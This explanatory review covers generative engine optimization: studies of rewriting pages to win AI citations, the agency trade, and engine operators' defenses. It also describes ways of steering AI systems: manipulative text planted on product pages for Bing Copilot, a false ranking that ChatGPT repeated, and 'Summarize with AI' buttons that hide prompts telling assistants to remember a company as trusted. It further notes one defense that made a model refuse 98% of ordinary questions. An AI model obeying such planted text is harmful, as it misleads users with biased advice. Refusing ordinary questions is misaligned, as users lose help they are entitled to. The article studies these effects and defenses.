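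When someone asks ChatGPT which air purifier to buy, the model may answer from its training or search the web. If it searches, a retrieval system picks candidate pages from an index, and a reranker, usually a slower, more accurate model, puts them in order. The system adds the top few to the language model's prompt, and the model writes an answer that cites some of them. The user may then click a link or buy something.

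Many requests never reach the second stage. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a critical survey of 45 studies, reports that ChatGPT answered 57.8% of the requests in *Don't Measure Once* (2026) without searching. The survey also cites work by Xu and colleagues on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above some search results. These appeared for 13.7% of 55,393 trending searches, but for 64.7% of the searches phrased as questions.

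Martinez writes a page's chance of being cited as a product of the chances at each stage. With retrieval and reranking as separate steps, it is

chance of citation = P(engine searches) × P(retrieval finds the page) × P(reranker keeps it) × P(model cites it),

where each probability assumes that the page got through the stage before. The table gives a hypothetical page before and after a rewrite.

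| Stage | Original page | Rewritten page |
|---|---|---|
| Engine searches | 50% | 50% |
| Retrieval finds the page | 40% | 30% |
| Reranker keeps it | 50% | 50% |
| Model cites it | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of citation | 4.0% | 3.75% |

The rewrite makes the model 25% more likely to cite the page once the model has the text. But the new wording matches fewer searches, so the page gets slightly fewer citations overall. An experimenter who gives the page directly to the model would see only the 25% gain.

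### The founding experiment and its "40%"

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) coined the term "generative engine optimization". They collected 10,000 queries and kept 1,000 for testing. For each query, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the text of Google's top five results, and it wrote an answer with citations. A language model then rewrote one of the five pages, chosen at random, and GPT-3.5 answered again. They tried nine kinds of rewrite, such as adding quotations, adding statistics, simplifying the language and stuffing the page with keywords.

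The main measure was the share of the answer that cited the page, weighted by sentence position. A sentence's weight falls exponentially with its position, so the last sentence counts about 37% as much as one at the very start. The five pages' shares add up to 100, so the average is 20. The chosen pages had a share of 19.3 before editing. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2, adding statistics to 25.2, and polishing the prose to 24.7. Keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7.

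The rise from 19.3 to 27.2 is an increase of about 41%, and the paper's abstract gives the boost in visibility as "up to 40%". Martinez notes that people often repeat this figure as a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. Ignoring the weights for position, the increase means that the page accounts for about 54 words of a 200-word answer instead of 39. The experiment didn't measure clicks or visits. It also couldn't show any change in search ranking, because the model was given all five pages, which fixed the first three probabilities in the formula at 1.

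The gains also reduced other pages' shares. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the share of the page Google had ranked fifth rose by 115%, while the top-ranked page's share fell by 30%. They saw this as a way for small sites to catch up with large ones. The result suggests that a low search rank matters less once the model has the page's text, but a small site that Google ranked fortieth would not have been among the five pages.

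They also tried some of the rewrites on Perplexity, a commercial AI search service, where quotations raised the share from 24.1 to 29.1. According to Martinez, this test used 200 queries and uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity did not have to find them either.

Some of the rewrites would count as gaming. In one example from the paper, the rewrite added the claim of "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" to a page about robots and jobs. Martinez points out that the experiment did not strictly require added statistics and references to be true. The measure rewards invented figures, which make a page worse, as well as genuine expert quotations, which may make it more useful.

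Newer models seem harder to influence this way. In *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), a study from the bank Capital One, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with two more recent open models. Adding quotations raised the share from 20.0 to 22.0 with one model and from 20.2 to 22.6 with the other, gains of about 10% and 12%. The best single rewrite for the first model was shortening the page, which the 2023 experiment hadn't tried.

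### More methods and more adopters

In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested nine rewriting methods, most of them from the 2023 paper, on about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. The queries covered six domains: retail products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. The researchers measured how many places earlier the model cited a page after the rewrite, rather than counting words. With GPT-4o mini writing the answers, only 3 of the 54 pairs of method and domain showed a statistically significant improvement, all in product recommendation. No pair showed a significant improvement with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

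The most successful method put a short summary for the model at the top of the document. For retail products, it moved the citation up by 0.36 places on average, although 61% of products stayed where they were and 13% fell, while 26% rose. Some methods did harm, such as adding statistics to pages about debates, which moved them down by 0.8 places. The significance test covered only improvements, so it could not show whether such drops were significant.

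Moving an unedited document to the front of the text given to the model had a much larger effect than rewriting it. In retail, the move raised the document by 2.77 places, almost eight times as much as the best rewrite. A document's place in that text normally depends on retrieval and reranking, so Puerto and colleagues concluded that traditional SEO still matters more than writing for the model.

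They then increased the number of documents using each method from one in ten to all ten. The average gain fell steadily to near zero. A simple model shows why it must fall. Suppose ten pages compete, and the method gives a page an 8% chance of overtaking each page above it that doesn't use the method. A lone adopter has an average of 4.5 pages above it, so it gains an average of 0.36 places, the same as the best retail result.

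| Adopters out of ten | Average gain per adopter | Average loss per other page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0 | none left |

The service becomes less valuable to the pages that already have it, but the last page without it loses 0.36 places, so it has as much reason to buy as the first adopter had. Once all ten pages have paid, they are back where they started. An intermediary can therefore keep finding customers for a method that ends up giving none of them an advantage. Readers may still benefit if the method makes pages clearer.

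Sourirajan and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured each page's share of the answer. They had between 0 and 80% of rival pages adopt a mixture of rewrites. Averaged over those levels, an unedited page's share fell from 20.0 to 18.0. When 80% of rivals had adopted rewrites, a page that used any single rewrite had a smaller share than an unedited page had before anyone optimized.

Sourirajan and colleagues' own tool reads the competing pages, then picks a combination of 15 rewrites. It raised the share to 32.6 when no rivals were optimizing, and lost only 11.4% of that when 80% of them were. But training it took up to 50 trial combinations for each of about 40,000 cases. A single shop could not run that many trials, though a large agency might. The tool also moved pages further from their original content. A language model that scored answers for faithfulness gave 8.29 with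 untouched pages and 4.90 with the tool's rewrites. The researchers reply, fairly, that this score also penalizes true additions, but they did not check how many of the additions were true.

### Text written to manipulate the model

A page can also carry text meant to steer the model directly. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested this on Microsoft's Bing Copilot with pages advertising invented cameras. Copilot recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time when it competed with real cameras from brands such as Nikon. Adding manipulative text to the invented camera's page raised the figure to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%. The researchers told Copilot to look on their test site, so this experiment also assumed that the engine had already found the page.

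In experiments where several of four competing products used such text, the sellers faced a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller got more recommendations by using it, whatever the others did. But when all of them used it, every product got fewer recommendations than if none had, partly because some models refused to recommend anything when they found several manipulative pages. Manipulative text can therefore reduce the total number of recommendations, which also leaves the person asking worse off, whereas ordinary rewrites only redistribute a fixed number of places, as in the table above. These results date from 2024, and the AI products have changed since.

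Competition over ordinary content may not settle down either. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* that if an engine credits only the closest matching source, in some cases at least one publisher always has a reason to change its page again.

### Putting retrieval back

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, built their own complete engine so that it had to retrieve a rewritten page again before the model could cite it. They used 2,700 queries to gather 171,003 web documents. BM25, a word-matching formula from the 1990s, retrieved candidates, a second model reranked them, and GPT-5 mini wrote the answers. For each query, the researchers picked one of the ten documents that had reached GPT-5 mini and had a language model rewrite it without knowing the query. They then put the rewritten document back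 in the index and ran the query again.

They tested ten kinds of rewrite on the body text alone, on the structural fields alone, and on both. The structural fields are the title, the headings, the short description written for search results, and the machine-readable labels in a page's code. The table shows averages over the ten kinds of rewrite.

| | Unedited | Body text rewritten | Structural fields rewritten | Both |
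|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the top 20 after retrieval | 58% | 53% | 71% | 67% |
| In the top 10 after reranking | 100% | 84% | 83% | 75% |
| Cited in the answer | 50% | 47% | 52% | 48% |

Rewriting the body text, the focus of most earlier work, lowered all three figures. Some rewrites replaced common words with rare ones, such as "eating" with "alimentary routines", so BM25 no longer matched the page to what people typed. AutoGEO, a method that learned its rules from how engines use documents, did worst. It made pages much longer, and the share in the top 20 fell to 37%.

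Two features of the design exaggerate the harm. Every document had made the top ten before the rewrite, so the second row could only fall. BM25 also matches exact words, while many current systems match by meaning as well. When Kim and colleagues used a retriever that also matched by meaning, body rewrites reduced top-20 appearances by about 2% instead of 9%. The retrievers inside ChatGPT and Gemini are secret, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer for them.

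The structural edits often improved the pages. In one case, the title "Panel Clarifies Advice" became "IOM Panel Clarifies Vitamin D Guidance", which makes the page's subject clearer to both people and search engines. Kim and colleagues also designed a method that treats each stage differently, putting key names in the structural fields and the main claim at the start of the body. It raised the citation rate from 50% to 58%. The gain is useful but much smaller than 40%, and the researchers achieved it on an engine whose workings they knew completely.

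### Invented brands on the live web

In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (November 2026), Kong, Wang and colleagues introduced LIVE-GEO, a test on commercial engines using public web pages. They invented 80 brands in unusual categories to avoid interference from existing companies, and published six versions of a product for each brand. One version was unedited, and the other five each used a different optimization method on the description and seven customer reviews. All six had the same specifications and prices within 0.2% of a common base, so almost any advantage one version had over another would come from gaming or presentation.

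The researchers gave ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini the addresses of the six pages and asked for a ranking. A method called CORE took first place for 76.3% of brands on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. CORE adds text to a page, checks how a model ranks the result, and revises the text until the ranking improves. Its last rounds used feedback from ChatGPT on products that had not yet won there, so its success on ChatGPT partly reflects tuning on the same products. It used no feedback from Grok or Gemini, which makes those two results more impressive.

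Claude ranked CORE last, with an average rank of 5.56 out of 6, and most often put the unedited version first. Claude received the text directly instead of opening the web pages, which can't alone explain the difference, because four other models that also received the text directly all ranked CORE first more often than any other version. The paper does not establish why Claude ranked CORE last. If a method wins on three engines and comes last on a fourth, an agency has to learn what works more than once.

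The order of the addresses also mattered. The table shows how often CORE came first when all prices were equal.

| Engine | Random order | CORE's page listed last | CORE's page listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 82.5% | 73.8% | 93.8% |
| Grok | 65.0% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 82.5% | 23.8% | 28.8% |

On ChatGPT, CORE's result in the random order falls between its results in the two fixed orders, as one would expect. On Gemini, CORE did far worse with its page fixed in first or last place than in the random order. The position of its own page can't explain that. The order of the other five pages might, or Gemini may have changed between runs. Kong and colleagues report repeating the same setup only for ChatGPT. Until someone explains the gap, the 66% for Gemini is much less reliable than it looks.

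The experiment also checked the numbers in the descriptions against the product specifications. All 80 descriptions written with the statistics method from the 2023 paper contained unsupported figures, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention", while only one of CORE's descriptions did. But the check didn't cover claims without numbers or the rewritten reviews, and a seller who rewrites customers' reviews is deceiving people even if every figure is right.

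Because LIVE-GEO supplied the addresses, it doesn't show that an engine would have found these pages unaided. In some runs the researchers supplied only a brand's main page and let the engine open the product pages from there, but the engine still didn't have to find the site itself. Being found may be the hardest part for a new company. Martinez cites a study by Sharma of 112 startups, in which ChatGPT recognized 99.4% of the products by name but mentioned them in only 3.3% of answers to general questions about their category. Perplexity's figures were 94.3% and 8.3%.

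### Answers that change from run to run

Measuring whether an edit to a page worked requires accounting for AI answers that change on their own. In July 2026, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (*Ask Again*, 2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 questions, repeating each question 50 times per engine from Germany and 50 times from the United States. Two answers from the same engine to the same question in the same country listed a different first item 32% of the time. The time between runs didn't explain this variation. ChatGPT's answers varied even when it used the same search query and cited the same sites.

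The sources that AI engines cite vary more from day to day than the brands they mention. Researchers usually measure this with the Jaccard index, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two lists of ten that share five items score 5/15, or 0.33. According to Martinez, *Don't Measure Once* followed four engines for 45 days and found scores of about 0.34 to 0.42 between the sources cited on different days. It reports 0.45 to 0.59 for the brands mentioned. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) used digital fingerprints of the cited pages to confirm that such changes come from the engines and not from edits to the pages.

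The sources used by different engines overlap even less. Grossman and colleagues compared ordinary Google results, AI Overviews and Gemini over 11,500 queries and found overlap scores of 0.11 to 0.18, roughly equivalent to two lists of ten pages sharing two or three. Slightly rewording a question also changed the sources of AI Overviews more than it changed ordinary search results. When Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala first every time, but Perplexity never mentioned it.

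*Don't Measure Once* suggests running each question seven or eight times as a starting point. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that eight runs almost always identify the item most often listed first if it leads by at least 40 percentage points. If the lead is 10 points or less, eight runs identify it only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time.

This makes it easy to mistake luck for success. Suppose a client's product comes first in 40% of answers, and an agency's work has no effect. If the agency asks the question eight times before the work and eight times after, the product has a 22% chance of coming first at least two more times in the second set, an apparent rise of 25 percentage points or more. An agency with 100 such clients could expect to have about 22 success stories for its website without falsifying any results.

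The agency would need nearly 400 runs before the work and as many after it to reliably detect a real rise from 40% to 50%. It could get them by pooling eight runs before and eight after from each of 50 clients. If it also tracked similar pages it hadn't changed, it could then learn whether a method works on average. Unstable answers weaken the client's position more than the agency's, because each client would still be unable to tell whether the method had worked for them.

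Auditors face the same problem. A regulator who suspects that sellers have manipulated an engine's advice on loans can't prove it with a few screenshots, and a change in the answers after a complaint may be random variation. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues got steadier answers to questions they had written themselves than to questions from existing collections, so an audit that uses its own questions may make an engine look more stable than it is for the public. They also sent every request without logging in, and an engine with access to a user's history may answer differently.

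### Visits from ChatGPT

Most sellers care more about customers than citations, but very little research has tracked whether optimized pages bring in customers. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth*, studied visits from ChatGPT to the website of Glasp, the company they work for. In January 2026 Glasp changed a section of its site containing hundreds of thousands of pages that answer questions about YouTube videos. It turned titles into questions, rewrote opening summaries as short answers, merged duplicate addresses, and created pages at addresses that AI crawlers had requested but that didn't exist. It left the rest of the site unchanged.

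Between January and May, visits from ChatGPT grew 6.1 times for the changed pages and 3.5 times for the untouched ones. The untouched pages presumably gained visits because more people were using ChatGPT to find websites. Visits to the changed pages grew about 1.75 times as much, and a model that also allowed for earlier trends put the effect at 1.82 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.31 to 2.54. An agency could have advertised the growth for the whole site, which was 5.7 times, but that figure overstates the effect of the changes.

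Watanabe and Nakayashiki then applied the same model to dates before January, when the pages had not yet been changed. One of those dates produced a bigger shift than the real one, and the overall test gave a p-value of 0.16, so they call their result suggestive. The comparison group is also weak, because visits to the untouched pages had fallen by more than half between July 2025 and January 2026, and part of their later growth was a recovery. The changes also included new pages, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of rewriting. Still, the study is more informative than a typical success story because it shows that most of the headline growth would probably have happened anyway.

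Martinez mentions one other result with a control group, a 20% increase in traffic that Zhang and colleagues report from a large commercial system. Their paper gives too little detail about the groups or the uncertainty for outsiders to judge the result.

### What an agency could honestly promise

An agency could cite good evidence that editing a page can change how a model uses it once the model has the text, but it could not promise how large the change would be, because that depends on the engine, the order of the pages and what competitors do. It would have even less basis for promising that engines will find the page. None of the studies Martinez reviewed shows a technique with a stable effect on discovery or on users' behavior across engines and over time.

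It was also hard to tell which method was best. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanity's Last Choice* that some tests let a method rewrite a whole page while others let it add only a short passage, so a higher score may reflect more freedom to edit instead of a better method. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) also notes that the usual test still gives the model a fixed set of documents.

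A better experiment would rewrite a random half of the pages on many real sites, ask engines ordinary questions that don't name those sites, and count citations and visits for several months. Watanabe and Nakayashiki propose something similar for their own site. A large agency has the client sites to do this, but would have little reason to publish a disappointing result or share a good one with competitors.

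## The trade in AI recommendations and the operators' response, 2024 to 2026

Companies began paying for places in AI answers before anyone had good evidence that the service brought in customers. Part of the attraction was that traffic from chatbots was growing quickly. By September 2025, people were following links from chatbots to websites more than 230 million times a month, three times as often as a year earlier, according to Similarweb figures that PPC Land (2026) takes from a Wall Street Journal investigation. But Ahrefs, which sells SEO software, found in August 2025 that ChatGPT still supplied only 0.19% of website traffic, compared with 41.9% from Google. In another Ahrefs study, AI search accounted for 0.5% of visits but 12.1% of signups, perhaps because people who click through from a chatbot have often already decided what to buy.

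### What clients buy

The cheapest product is monitoring. *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) describes how vendors such as Profound, Peec AI and Semrush put a fixed list of questions to AI engines and record how often the answers mention or cite a brand. HubSpot, a marketing software company, charges $50 a month for such a tool. Goodie AI, from the founder of the marketing agency NoGood, starts at $399 a month for five engines and 100 questions, according to *Goodie AI* (Everything-PR, 2026). *GEO Services Cost* (Moraru, 2026) puts the fees of agencies that also do the optimizing at $10,000 to more than $50,000 a month.

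*Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a researcher could audit several engines through their public interfaces for $50 to $300. Because asking the questions costs so little, an agency's client is paying mostly for someone to interpret the answers and act on them.

Investors have backed the monitoring firms. Profound raised $55 million over two rounds in 2025, and Evertune has raised $19 million since 2024, according to *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？* (古廿, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Azoma raised $4 million, and its clients include Mars and Colgate.

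Much of the trade consists of SEO firms that have added a second service. Semrush sells both services and also owns Search Engine Land, a trade publication that reports on Google's rule changes. First Page Sage, the agency at the center of the Journal's investigation, started in SEO. Public relations firms have joined in because AI engines often cite the press. In *The New Search War* (Watson, 2026), a co-founder of S99 PR argues that the way to appear in AI answers is through press coverage, which his firm sells.

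OpenAI has also begun to work with the trade. *Selling On ChatGPT* (Baker, 2026) announces a September webinar in which OpenAI explains how to sell products through ChatGPT, and the agency Go Fish explains how ChatGPT crawls and cites pages. ChatGPT's search feature was less than two years old at the time. OpenAI sells ads in ChatGPT, so the agencies' clients are also potential advertisers.

### Gartner's forecast of a 25% fall in search

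In February 2024 the research firm Gartner forecast that traditional search volume would fall 25% by 2026. Wen and colleagues still cited the forecast in 2026 as a sign that people were replacing search with AI.

The forecast looks wrong. In May 2025 Apple's head of services said that browsing in Safari had recently fallen for the first time in 20 years, and blamed language models. Google replied that its total queries were still growing, as Fortune (2025) reports. Both statements could be true, because Safari is only one browser. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, once asked whether ChatGPT would kill Google, but concluded in 2026 that people use both, often for the same purchase.

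Google doesn't publish regular search totals, so the exact change is uncertain. But if Google handles nine in ten searches, a 25% fall in total volume would have required its own volume to drop by at least a sixth, even if every other search engine had disappeared. Such a drop in the year and a half after Google reported growth would have been hard to hide from its advertisers.

The number of clicks fell. A Pew Research Center study, which 古廿 cites, found that people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of Google searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of those that didn't. Some of that gap may exist because summaries appear for questions that need no click. Fewer clicks hurt a publisher that depends on visits as much as fewer searches would, but a company that sells software or hot tubs can still gain when the AI answer recommends it, even if nobody clicks.

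### How a campaign works

Wen and colleagues worked out the usual method from the websites and technical blogs of Profound, Goodie AI, AirOps and AthenaHQ:

1. The firm picks a topic, such as the best moisturizers, and has a language model write many versions of the questions a buyer might ask.
2. It puts these questions to several live engines, over and over, and records which brands each engine names, in what order, and which pages it cites.
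3. From these records it maps the sites that each engine prefers for the topic.
4. It writes text for those sites. Part of the text resembles the likely questions, so that the engine's search will find it, and the rest makes the case for the client.
5. It publishes the text on the client's site and on outside platforms such as Reddit, then asks the questions again and adjusts.

The many versions in the first step matter because engines react to small changes in wording. When Wen and colleagues paraphrased 30 questions, every paraphrase changed the set of sites that Google's Gemini models cited.

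Most academic tests skip the search step, and the five that Wen and colleagues reviewed also changed only the owner's site. Agencies work with the whole engine, place text on other sites and track their clients for months, but they rarely use a comparison group.

Studies of the searches ChatGPT runs suggest why some content works. Tomek Rudzki of Peec AI collected 5 million search queries that AI engines generated in April 2026. Rijo reports that ChatGPT ran about two searches per question and added the word "best" to 15% of them. A page titled "10 Best Ecommerce Platforms" matches such a search even if the user never typed "best".

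In a smaller study with less encouraging results for newcomers, the consultant Suganthan Mohanadasan examined 27 ChatGPT conversations in July 2026. In 21 of them, ChatGPT's first search named a brand that the user hadn't mentioned. Brands named in these searches appeared in the answer 68.9% of the time, against 2.1% for brands found only in the pages it retrieved. The gap suggests that a planted page has much less influence in markets the model already has information about. It doesn't show that being named in a search causes a recommendation, because ChatGPT presumably searches for brands it already associates with the topic.

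First Page Sage's clients tend to be in markets that it doesn't know. Many of these clients are mid-sized makers of products such as industrial fittings. Its chief executive, Evan Bailyn, described placing what the agency calls a "brand authority statement" on at least ten websites, most of them owned by other clients. If several company blogs call a hot tub "highest-rated for sciatica", that can be enough for ChatGPT to list it first when someone asks for the best hot tub for sciatica.

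This resembles the link alliances of the early 2000s, with praise in place of links. It also gives large agencies another advantage, since each new client brings a website the agency can use to praise the others. Bailyn said that AI platforms now supply 44% of his clients' referrals, but companies that hire a GEO agency are not typical. The method has limits. One client wanted ChatGPT to stop describing it as based in China, but the agency couldn't help because major news outlets had already reported that it was.

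### Companies that rank themselves first

A company can publish the ranking itself instead of using the network. The Atlantic's *Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized*, from June 2026, found at least 60 ranked lists of e-commerce software on Shopify's blog, all with Shopify in first place. The project-management company ClickUp had published nearly 300 such lists, and the design company Figma at least six. When the reporter asked ChatGPT for the best way to set up an online shop, it named Shopify first and cited Shopify's own rankings.

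The citations show that ChatGPT used the lists, but they don't show that it would have answered differently without them. Shopify is one of the best-known companies in its market, and a neutral reviewer might well have ranked it first too. Figma told the magazine that its lists help people understand what it does and how it compares with other tools. The harm is clearer for a user who mistakes the answer for independent advice.

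Sellers who copied the tactic seem to have had mixed results. Outpace SEO's *Self-Promotion Listicles* describes large brands that lost much of their Google search visibility in January 2026, mainly in the blog and guide sections where such lists were most common. Search Engine Roundtable's *Is Google Hitting Self-Promotional Listicles Hard Again?* similarly describes lists that bring immediate results but later do poorly in ordinary search. It also reports that other thin pages aimed at language models lost rank, so Google's systems may have detected something other than the lists themselves.

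The SEO consultant Lily Ray analyzed 100 lists that companies had written to market themselves to other businesses. In *How Self-Promotional Listicles in AI Search May Backfire and Benefit Competitors*, Ray concluded that Google sometimes cites a company's list but recommends the competitors on it.

Engines also appear to be shifting their citations toward other sources. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* reports, from the agency's own data on 16 industries, that Wikipedia's share of citations rose from 3.6% to 5.9% and Reddit's nearly tripled as the share for lists fell. But in education, Google's AI Overviews cited more lists while ChatGPT cited fewer. Citing Reddit does not protect engines from gaming either, since sellers were already posing as ordinary users there.

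### The hot dog champion

In early 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested how easily he could plant a false claim in AI answers. He published an article on his personal website ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a South Dakota contest that never happened, and put himself first. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours.

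Almost nobody searches for the subject Germain chose, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out, so his page had no competition, which made the test easier. When Business Insider reporter Katie Notopoulos published a rival ranking with herself on top, the AI answer still named Germain. He thought hers probably failed because a BBC article and several blogs had by then repeated his claim while debunking it. An engine that counts mentions may treat a correction as further support for the claim.

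Nick Koudas, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the Journal that a model is harder to sway on subjects it has a lot of information about. That fits both reporters' results, but it leaves people asking about obscure products, local firms or new medical devices less protected. Germain also found real cases of manipulation, including AI answers about a medical product that relied on a fake study its seller had put online.

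### Cheap packages in China

China had 602 million users of generative AI by December 2025, and sellers there offer GEO even to the smallest businesses. Packages cost from 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) to several thousand yuan, 古廿 reports. Many sellers guarantee a place in the top three recommendations of chatbots such as Doubao, Kimi and DeepSeek, and send screenshots as proof.

A screenshot of a chatbot's recommendation proves very little when its answers vary. If a chatbot recommends a company in 10% of its answers, a seller who asks the question 20 times has an 88% chance of seeing the company at least once, and can screenshot only that answer.

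One moving company registered several social media accounts on its seller's advice and posted articles for almost a month, but never appeared in an AI answer. It had spent several thousand yuan and struggled to get a refund. A logistics firm founded in 2024 found that its seller had written articles celebrating the firm's tenth anniversary and describing a factory it didn't have. Clients have to answer for false claims like these, even when the seller made them up.

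In March 2026 state television's annual consumer rights show, 3·15, featured a GEO program that took a few minutes to write more than ten articles about a product that didn't exist, with exaggerated specifications and fake reviews. According to Wen and colleagues, the OECD's register of AI incidents also lists a Chinese case from 2026 in which chatbots allegedly recommended fictitious or poor products.

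In April nearly 40 media outlets, industry bodies, universities and technology companies signed a voluntary initiative against planting false information. A reputable agency may sign to distinguish itself from the others, but a seller of 9.9-yuan packages has little reputation to protect.

### Instructions hidden behind a button

Some companies have tried to influence users' AI assistants directly. In February 2026, Microsoft reported on "Summarize with AI" buttons that carried hidden instructions. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores that instruction, it may favor the company in later conversations on other topics.

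Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found more than 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The researchers traced the practice to free tools marketed as an SEO shortcut for language models, so a company could adopt it by installing a plugin.

Microsoft found the prompts in links that passed through email, so it would have missed many buttons that appeared only on websites. But it counted attempts and didn't measure how many recommendations had changed. It reported that the effect varied between assistants and over time.

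The company said it filters known prompts of this type, separates a user's instructions from outside content, and lets people view and delete what Copilot has stored about them. In several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior that others had reported, which is some evidence that the defenses work in Copilot. Such links also targeted ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, and the company's results don't show whether those assistants are protected. An agency or auditor who tests an engine from a fresh account would miss this manipulation, because it affects only people who clicked the links.

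### Google's rules and everyone else's

Google first responded to self-promoting lists in April 2026, when a spokesperson told The Verge that the company knew about them and had protections in both search and Gemini, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Is Aware Of And Warns Against Self-Serving Listicles* (2026).

In May 2026, Google added attempts to manipulate "generative AI responses in Google Search" to the definition of spam in its policies. The old definition covered techniques to deceive users or manipulate search into ranking content highly, according to Schwartz's comparison of the two texts in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Google wanted to make clear that its rules cover all of search, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026), a news item from May 15.

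The change added no new list of forbidden practices, so site owners have to work out how the existing rules about links and hidden text apply to AI answers. A company may be within the rules if it ranks itself first in an honest comparison, but it probably breaks the rule on scaled content if it publishes 300 near-identical lists. The penalties also stayed the same. Google can lower a site's rank or remove it from the results.

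Google finished rolling out a spam update by June 26. Search Engine Roundtable described it in a headline that week as hitting hard, but lost traffic doesn't measure whether AI answers became more reliable. Measuring that would have required asking the same questions many times before and after the update and checking which recommendations relied on planted pages.

The policy also covers only Google Search. ChatGPT was still citing Shopify's lists when The Atlantic ran its test after the change. Google's penalties may affect ChatGPT indirectly, since court filings show that OpenAI has bought copies of Google's results from companies that scrape them. OpenAI told the Journal that it works to detect and disrupt sources with low credibility or signs of covert influence, and Google said that Gemini filters its data. Neither company gave figures that would let an outsider judge how well these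 measures work.

Google's 2024 policy on publishers that rent out space now varies by region. Outside the European Economic Area, Google's staff can still demote the rented pages by hand. Inside it, Google can only treat them as separate from the main site, so that they rank on their own merits. If AI Overviews draw on the same rankings, a page that Google demotes in the United States could still supply an answer in France.

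Operators have also told site owners more about how to appear in answers. Google requires that a page be in its index and eligible to show a text preview, and OpenAI requires that the site not block its search crawler. In February 2026 Microsoft's Bing added a dashboard that shows owners how often its AI cites their pages and which search queries led to those citations. Google later added a report without the queries, which Seer Interactive's *Seer's AI "Need-To-Knows" for June 2026* (2026) called "mostly useless". Bing's free data gives small shops, as well as spammers, some of what an agency would otherwise have to learn by asking the engine thousands of questions.

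### Defenses tested in the laboratory

Traditional search defenses still stop most of the older tricks. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) cites a study in which AI search engines filtered out 98.2% of traditional black-hat SEO during retrieval, but text written for the language model was more likely to get through.

Zheng and colleagues tested possible defenses against this manipulation. For each of 247 questions, they took five web pages and had a model rewrite one of them in two ways. One rewrite improved the presentation and kept the facts. The other used the same techniques and added a false claim, supported by invented experts or studies. Three open language models then answered the questions, and a judge model gave an attack full credit if the answer stated the false claim and half credit if it hedged.

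| Defense | Attack success | Clean passages removed | Honestly optimized passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | – | – |
| Granite Guardian | 54.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 52.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| C-GEO Guard | 29.2% | 2.3% | 2.2% |

IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard are general safety filters that detect harmful content, and a false claim about a hot tub is not harmful in that sense. With one model, Granite Guardian made the attack slightly more successful, apparently because it removed passages that contradicted the false claim. A third method had the model check its answer against the pages it had retrieved. This can't work well when those pages contain the false claim, and the method led one model to refuse 98% of ordinary questions.

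C-GEO Guard, the researchers' own filter, compares each passage with typical examples of eight kinds of manipulation and removes any passage that is too similar. Most searches are probably clean, so even its seemingly low error rate could lead it to remove more legitimate passages than manipulated ones. If one search in 100 included a distorted page, then at about 11 passages per search, the filter would remove roughly 26 passages from the 99 clean searches and one from the search under attack.

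Readers would hardly notice, because other passages usually cover the same facts, and the accuracy of answers to clean questions barely changed. But the publishers lose a citation and have no way of knowing why.

The filter was also less effective against unfamiliar attacks. When another model wrote the distorted pages from independently written instructions, the filter cut their success by 32% instead of 47%. Zheng and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about the filter or who planted the same claim on several sites. Agencies already plant the same claim on several sites, and they could learn about the filter by probing.

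*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Its system, GEO Defender, retrains the part of the engine that ranks pages and gives the language model written advice about suspicious sources. In tests with one optimized page among ten candidates, five leading models used that page as a source in 50.3% of answers without the defense and 6.2% with it. Their use of the other pages rose slightly with the defense.

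But the optimized pages in this test kept the facts of the originals. Li and colleagues count such a page as an attack because its author wanted more citations, whereas Zheng and colleagues treat nearly the same rewrite as legitimate. An engine that picked one of the ten pages at random would use the optimized one 10% of the time, and GEO Defender pushes that page below this rate. A clinic that hired an editor to make its advice clearer could be worse off than if it had left the page alone.

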